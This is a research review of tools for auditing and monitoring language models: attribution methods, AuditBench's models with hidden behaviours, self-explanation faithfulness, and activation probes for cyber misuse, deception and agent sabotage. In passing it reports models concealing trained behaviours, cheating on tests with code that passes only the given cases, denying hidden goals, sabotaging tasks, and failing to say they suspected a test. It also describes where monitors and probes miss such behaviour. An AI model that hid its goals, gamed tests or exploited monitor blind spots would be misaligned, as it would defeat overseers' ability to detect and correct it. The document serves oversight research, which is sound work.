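To find out what the tools were measuring, the researchers used each tool to score each field in 80 car-buying models, then looked at what explained the differences between scores. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% for gradients, but at most 2.3% for the logit lens and several versions of the sparse autoencoder. For the logit lens, which field was being scored accounted for 47% of the variation, so a field like "brand" tended to get a similar score whether or not the rule used it.

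Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track how the model decides, while the other tools mostly reflect the identity and value of each field. But the value accounted for very little, one sparse autoencoder method tracked neither the field nor the rule, and the analysis left out circuit tracing. The agent received up to about 200,000 tokens of circuit output, so circuit tracing may have done poorly partly because GPT-5.1 couldn't make sense of so much material. The sparse autoencoders and transcoders came from a ready-made collection for the original Gemma model and may have fitted the fine-tuned copies less well.

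The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the worst case, so it is consistent with the success of gradients here. Token attribution suited the 720 models because they had simple rules and fields that matched particular words in the prompt. The scores also ignored the sign of each gradient, so a field's positive and negative effects in different inputs didn't cancel out.

Zhong and colleagues didn't test a supervised probe, so their results are only indirect evidence about probes. A probe for the car's brand would probably have the same weakness as the logit lens, since it could detect the brand whether or not the rule used it. A probe trained to detect the model's decision wouldn't help either, because applying it to a new car requires running the model on that car, which already gives the answer.

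Pando tests global understanding, since the agent has to predict answers across the whole range of inputs from a single rule. But the range is very narrow, because the inputs always have the same ten fields and the answer is always yes or no.

### Finding an unknown behaviour

In Pando the agent knows which decision it has to predict, but someone auditing a chat assistant may not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studied this harder problem with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising the work of Anthropic researchers but not that of other users. The models had also learned not to admit to these behaviours.

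An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model through chat and, in most conditions, one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language-model judge checked whether any was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The three best tools were black-box, meaning they need no access to the model's activations. Each used a second language model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. Success rose to 58.0% with the tool that made the target model continue plain text, 53.2% with the one that made it write the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% with the one that made it begin its reply with chosen words. The same techniques hardly helped when the agent had to write every prompt itself, so the variety of prompts accounted for much of the benefit.

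The effect of white-box tools, which read or change activations, depended on how researchers had trained the target model. The tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered average success by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

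Results were more favourable in some individual cases. Sparse autoencoder features about regulation and government helped the agent discover one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. But two of the black-box tools led it to the same discovery in 15 of 16 runs.

A tool can also produce poor results even when its output contains useful evidence, because the agent may fail to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

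This comparison is less controlled than Pando's. Zhong and colleagues point out that AuditBench doesn't limit the number of black-box queries. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and a third white-box tool used 50 fixed prompts, while the black-box tools could keep producing new ones. Plain-text continuation worked best on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, where it succeeded in up to 87% of runs, but those models may have been reproducing their training documents. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

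AuditBench didn't include a supervised probe, and a probe is poorly suited to searching for an unknown property. The benchmark measures whether an agent can find a general description of a behaviour, not whether that description predicts when the behaviour will occur. An agent can succeed by guessing that a model favours Russia without knowing which questions make it do so.

### Attributions and self-explanations in words

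Researchers can compare attributions with explanations that a model writes itself by turning the attributions into sentences. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made this comparison for three models with seven to eight billion parameters. The models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including questions that the passage did not answer. GPT-5-mini received a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

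| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Highest-scoring sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its highest-scoring words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attributions rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Highest-scoring words alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

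The reasoning traces helped most, and single words were useless without their context. But the explanations in the third row contain everything in the second row and more, yet for two of the three models they produced only about half to three-fifths of the second row's gain. Additional information can't make an ideal predictor worse, so these figures also measure how the presentation of an explanation affects GPT-5-mini's predictions.

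The advantage of reasoning traces is partly trivial, because a trace can already cover the subject of the follow-up question. In one example, the trace noted that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question asked when that office was founded. GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The trace helped because of this overlap, not because it revealed a general habit of the model.

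Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning traces to predict other models' answers. Traces from Llama-3-8B added 24.0 points when predicting Llama's own answers and 18.2 points on average when predicting those of the other two models. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore had little to do with the particular model and probably came from information about the passage.

The ranking of explanations also depends on the test questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, and created follow-up questions by changing each one in several ways. On these questions, reasoning traces had no advantage over justifications written after the answer. With a weaker language model as the predictor, traces raised accuracy by 30 points on average and justifications by 32. With a stronger predictor,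 the gains were 15 and 16 points, since it already did better without an explanation.

Those gains may be inflated. On one type of question, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, below the 50% expected by chance. It was allowed not to guess, so part of the improvement could come from guessing more often. Explanations also improved the predictions of the study's human participants, who had to guess every time.

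### What a model's own explanation adds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the largest of these studies, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted the tested models' answers for profiles that differed from the originals in at most two features. The explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

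The paper also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the best GPT-5 models, their own explanations achieved 35.9% of the possible improvement and the substitutes achieved 31.7%. The difference was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in all five model families. The paper takes this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent but small, and explanations from a model with no access to the one being explained still gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit probably comes from describing a sensible way to judge the case that many models share.

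Explanations that help on average can also fail badly in some cases. For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong prediction. In one scenario, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, and explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. After the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. On moral dilemmas, explanations achieved only 6% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% on diabetes cases.

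Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat single runs as definitive evidence about faithfulness. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would achieve 78% of the possible improvement, while the explanations achieved 36%. Randomness therefore explains some, but less than half, of the explanations' shortfall.

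These results support the general claim that self-explanations usually help predict a model's answers to very similar questions. They provide much less evidence about whether anyone could learn the model's overall decision rule from those explanations. Each explanation only has to work for profiles close to the original, so a reader who collected a hundred of them might still be unable to predict the model's answer in an unusual case.

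### Predictors that ignore the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models used as predictors often solve the task themselves and make little use of the explanation. The researchers tested attributions, written reasons and concept-based explanations of text classifiers. Concept-based explanations are the closest of the three to a global explanation, because they list the concepts that matter for each class across many texts. The predictors first saw the explanations and then predicted the classifier's output for new texts.

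The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a predictor that always chose the correct label would score 50%. Yet predictors given only the task description and class names scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, probably because the same texts were hard for them too. Explanations raised the scores of three of the four predictors only slightly and lowered the fourth's.

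On film reviews, the predictors gave the review's correct label nearly 100% of the time, whatever explanation they saw. They seem to have judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the output of the classifier, which was wrong about half of them. The content of an explanation could matter little. In a test with the professions of dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described the concept for dentists with words like "dentistry" and "teeth" and another with words like "scholarship" and "professor", but both received an average score of 0.712.

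Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" prevents the predictor from relying on what it knows about the classes, but it also lets an explanation score well by revealing the hidden names. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that only stated which name belonged to which label. It scored higher than every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

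A predictor that ignores explanations makes good ones look useless. This fault can't explain the gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which might be larger with a predictor that made more use of the explanations. An explanation that gives away the answer has the opposite effect, since it improves predictions without any understanding of the model. The reasoning traces in Hong and Roth's study of Wikipedia questions are open to this objection.

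Poché and colleagues used predictors with at most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning, so stronger models may use explanations better. They recommend using several predictors, more test cases in which the classifier is wrong, and tasks that general knowledge can't solve. Pando already meets the last condition because its rules are random, so knowing which cars are worth buying doesn't help predict which ones a model will recommend.

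## Probes on new inputs and in deployed systems

A probe's accuracy on held-out reviews is evidence of how well it works on reviews like those in its training data. A developer monitoring a deployed model needs evidence that the probe works more broadly, because users will send kinds of text that nobody thought to include in that data. When a classifier's new inputs come from a different distribution than its training data, researchers call this distribution shift. An ordinary held-out set can't reveal the errors this shift causes, because it comes from the same distribution as the training data.

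### From short prompts to long ones

Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem with their probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes mainly on short prompts, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough to hold a short request among several code repositories. Training on prompts of that length cost 22 times as much, so they looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

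Whether a probe flags a prompt can depend heavily on how it combines the evidence from different tokens. Suppose a probe scores each token of a harmful request 4 and every other token −1, and flags the prompt if the overall score is above 0. A 20-token request might come with 20 other tokens or with 99,980.

| Method of combining scores | 40-token prompt | 100,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.5 | −1.0 |
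| Attention weights | 4.0 | −0.9 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 |

For the attention weights, I assume that $q \cdot y_j$ is 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the others, so each harmful token gets about 148 times the weight of any other token. In the long prompt, the other tokens still have 97% of the weight because there are so many of them. The maximum doesn't depend on how many other tokens there are.

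However, using the maximum token score can cause false alarms. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a misleadingly high score, independently of the others. A harmless 40-token prompt then has a 0.04% chance of containing such a score, and a harmless 100,000-token prompt has a 63% chance.

Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a compromise. Their probe takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens, and then the highest of these averages:

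$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 4 among nine scoring −1 gives an average of only −0.5, while ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring 4, give an average of 4. The next table compares this probe with several alternatives.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
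|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Maximum over single tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Kramár and colleagues found that the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, yet they write that attention weights cause too many false alarms on long prompts.

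The linear probe's overall miss rate depends on how many of the attacks are long. It misses about 22% of attacks if one in ten is long and 56% if half are, so a single accuracy figure is meaningful only for a stated range of inputs. The table also shows that a probe's failure on new inputs is weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant information. Gemini's activations on long prompts contained enough information for the window-based probe, so the linear probe failed because of how it combined them.

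The window-based probe still missed 26% of attacks in conversations with several turns. The training data contained only 41 attacks of this type.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A text monitor costs far more than a probe, which reuses activations that the model has already computed. A cascade combines the two by using the text monitor only when the probe's score $s$ falls between two thresholds:

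$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the text monitor's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the text monitor and got a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Their error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The error bars overlap at most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The paper gives two different figures for the share of prompts sent to Flash at the most accurate setting, 8% and about 3%.

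Other developers have also combined probes with text classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which a lightweight classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. This design cut computation by a factor of 5.4, and adding linear probes to the external classifiers improved detection further.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used training examples written by GPT-4o, then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts and conversations about mental health.

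The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models, which need about a million times as much computation. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, 100,000 conversations would produce 43 correct alarms and 999 false ones. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, not as the only safeguard.

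Probes that took the maximum over tokens did worse here than probes that averaged or used attention. The stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole conversation, whereas a request for a cyberattack can be a small part of a prompt. The best way to combine tokens therefore depends on the property being detected as well as the length of the text.

McKenzie and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. People who checked a sample largely agreed with the labels. A single word could also mislead the probe, which flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" but not the same question without "emergency".

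In a 2026 course project, Wiryadi translated the test data into Indonesian without retraining the probes, and average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.905 to 0.896 on one model and from 0.897 to 0.887 on another. This suggests that the probes don't depend mainly on particular English words, despite the example with "emergency".

### Deception

Probes for deception transfer less reliably. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined a method that Goldowsky-Dill and others introduced in 2025. The method trains a probe on pairs of examples that contain the same factual statement, one beginning with an instruction to be honest and the other with an instruction to be deceptive. It leaves out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe has to detect the effect of the instruction rather than whether the statement is true.

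Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading, but also flagged harmless fiction and role-play. When they applied the method to Gemma 2 9B, the average AUROC across ten datasets was only 0.689. On one dataset, where the model was under pressure to contradict facts it had learned, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

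They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single wording raised the average AUROC to 0.721, and choosing the best wording for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The second figure is an upper bound, because they chose each wording by its score on the test data.

Probes trained on part of each dataset did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore differ between deceptive and honest answers within almost every dataset, but not in the same way each time. Some of these probes may have learned quirks of their dataset, like the probe that identified benchmarks instead of types of reasoning.

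*Rift* (2026) presents evidence for a more general signal of deception. It describes each activation by its cosine similarity to 48 shared anchors, which makes models with activations of different lengths comparable. A detector built on Qwen could detect deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and the signal also transferred between languages. However, the deceptive examples came from role-play and from a game in which the model had to make a user believe something false. Natarajan and colleagues found such instructed lies the easiest to detect, and their standard probe reached 0.984 on one dataset of them. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest.

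Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to overcome the problem with more varied training data. They collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds and trained probes to detect statements that the model believes are false. To monitor an agent, they added a question after each of its actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" If the probe scores "No" as much more false than "Yes", the agent probably did something the user did not ask for.

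On simulated sabotage by a large Qwen model, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, an open-weight language model. The probes were still improving when the researchers had used all their training data.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes. The researchers had told the agents to pursue a hidden task, and the text monitors saw neither the agents' system prompts nor their reasoning. The probes read the agents' activations, which can carry information from the system prompt. A monitor that reads the reasoning might have done better, so the result shows only that probes can beat monitors that see just the agents' actions.

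Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another, so the text alone doesn't show whether a model is lying. The probes had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of eight such models, and 0.63 on the worst. But asking the models whether they had been truthful, and using the probabilities they gave to "Yes" and "No", worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probes. Much of what the probes detected could therefore be detected without access to activations.

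One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but not to free users. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. A probe can therefore miss a tendency that is inactive during the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false alarms could be a problem in real deployments.

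### Sparse-autoencoder features as inputs

A sparse autoencoder might help a probe generalise. If one of the autoencoder's features represents exactly the concept being probed, the probe could use that feature instead of accidental patterns in the activation. This should help most when there are few training examples or when the inputs differ from the training data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. They compared this probe with five kinds of classifier trained on ordinary activations.

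The researchers chose a method for each dataset by its score on validation data and then measured its test score, once with sparse-autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. Choosing by test score would have favored any new method, because adding candidates raises the chance that one scores well by luck. With plenty of data, the sparse-autoencoder probes were chosen on 14 of 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. They brought no consistent gain when there were few training examples, even as few as two, or when the classes were very unequal. In a separate comparison with ordinary logistic regression, they also didn't help when some labels were wrong.

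On eight datasets with a distribution shift, they often did worse than ordinary probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a text. A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The feature represented the English phrase rather than the concept, although its description, "mentions of living rooms", fits both.

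The features helped find faults in the data. One that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT examples more often ended in a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find this fault by checking which words an ordinary probe responded to most.

However, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that sparse-autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones when little computation is available at inference time. When more is available, it recommends asking the model a relevant question before applying the probe, much as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. The results of such comparisons depend on how strong the ordinary probes are. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, sparse-autoencoder probes that used all tokens won on 19.6% of datasets against probes that read only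 the last token, but on 8.7% once an attention probe was added to the comparison.

### A million labelled passages

Some of the strongest results in this area come from Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters. It keeps a running summary of the conversation, which it updates at every token to give a new score. The researchers trained it on 1,041,072 labelled passages, each covering one request, action or explanation in a conversation between a user and an AI agent.

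They compared it with Kimi K3 as a text monitor. They set the threshold for each so that at most 5% of harmless validation conversations would raise an alarm.

| Result on test data | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations with harmful passages detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

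The probe's main advantage over Kimi K3 is in locating harm, since the two perform almost equally well on whole conversations. Only part of its lead on passages comes from raising more alarms. Alfano and colleagues also measured the area under the curve for false-alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.884 and Kimi K3 scored 0.781.

The probe had far more training for this task than Kimi K3. A language model had labelled the training and test passages by answering a series of policy questions, often in many steps. The probe was trained on over a million of these labels and learned how the procedure handles borderline cases. Kimi K3 received a written policy and had one attempt per passage. As Alfano and colleagues acknowledge, a probe can beat a single attempt without being better than the procedure that produced its labels. The comparison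 included no language model trained on the same passages, so it doesn't show that access to activations gives an advantage.

The text monitor flagged fewer harmless inputs in some other tests. At the stricter 1% setting, the probe detected 67.6% of isolated harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 detected 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions at the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 judged whole sessions in that test.

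The source and variety of the training data also mattered. A version of the probe trained only on artificial conversations scored 0.937 on new artificial conversations, but 0.698 on conversations from deployment and outside suppliers. Replacing part of the training set with conversations from those sources, while keeping the number of passages about the same, raised the score on such conversations to 0.836 and lowered the score on artificial ones only to 0.930.

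The labels also determine what a probe learns to detect. In a separate experiment, Alfano and colleagues trained one probe with a label for each passage and another with one label for each conversation. The second was slightly better at identifying harmful conversations (0.958 against 0.947) but much worse at finding the harmful requests in them (0.641 against 0.900). Even the main probe flagged 21% of the supposedly harmless passages in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless ones. Some of these passages looked harmful on inspection, but the preceding text may also have affected the probe's output.

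### Detection and explanation in practice

AI companies use probes alongside other methods. Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI document as an example of monitoring both an agent's actions and its reasoning trace. They also cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that training had accidentally put pressure on what models write in their traces, which could make the traces less informative.

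Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with a pair of language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that reconstructs the activation from the description. This revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The method doesn't trace circuits, and a description could mislead a human reader even if it allows a good reconstruction.

The Gemini probe can be useful without explaining the model's behaviour. It scores the user's prompt, and the score is the same whether Gemini goes on to help or refuses.

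If a probe works on many kinds of input without retraining, the model must encode the property the probe was trained to detect, or something closely related to it, similarly in all of them.

That related property could be the topic, in which case a probe for cyberattacks might flag any text about computer security. Kramár and colleagues tested this with harmless security requests, such as questions about a past data breach. Their chosen probe flagged 6.7% of these, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 91.4% of short attacks. The topic seems to raise the score somewhat, but the probe mostly responds to whether a request is harmful. Their probe includes an MLP, which could have learned part of this distinction. But a linear probe, which can learn much less, also detected 86% of short attacks and flagged only 11% of the harmless security requests. This is good evidence that Gemini's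 activations differ between harmful and harmless requests on the same subject, at least in short prompts.
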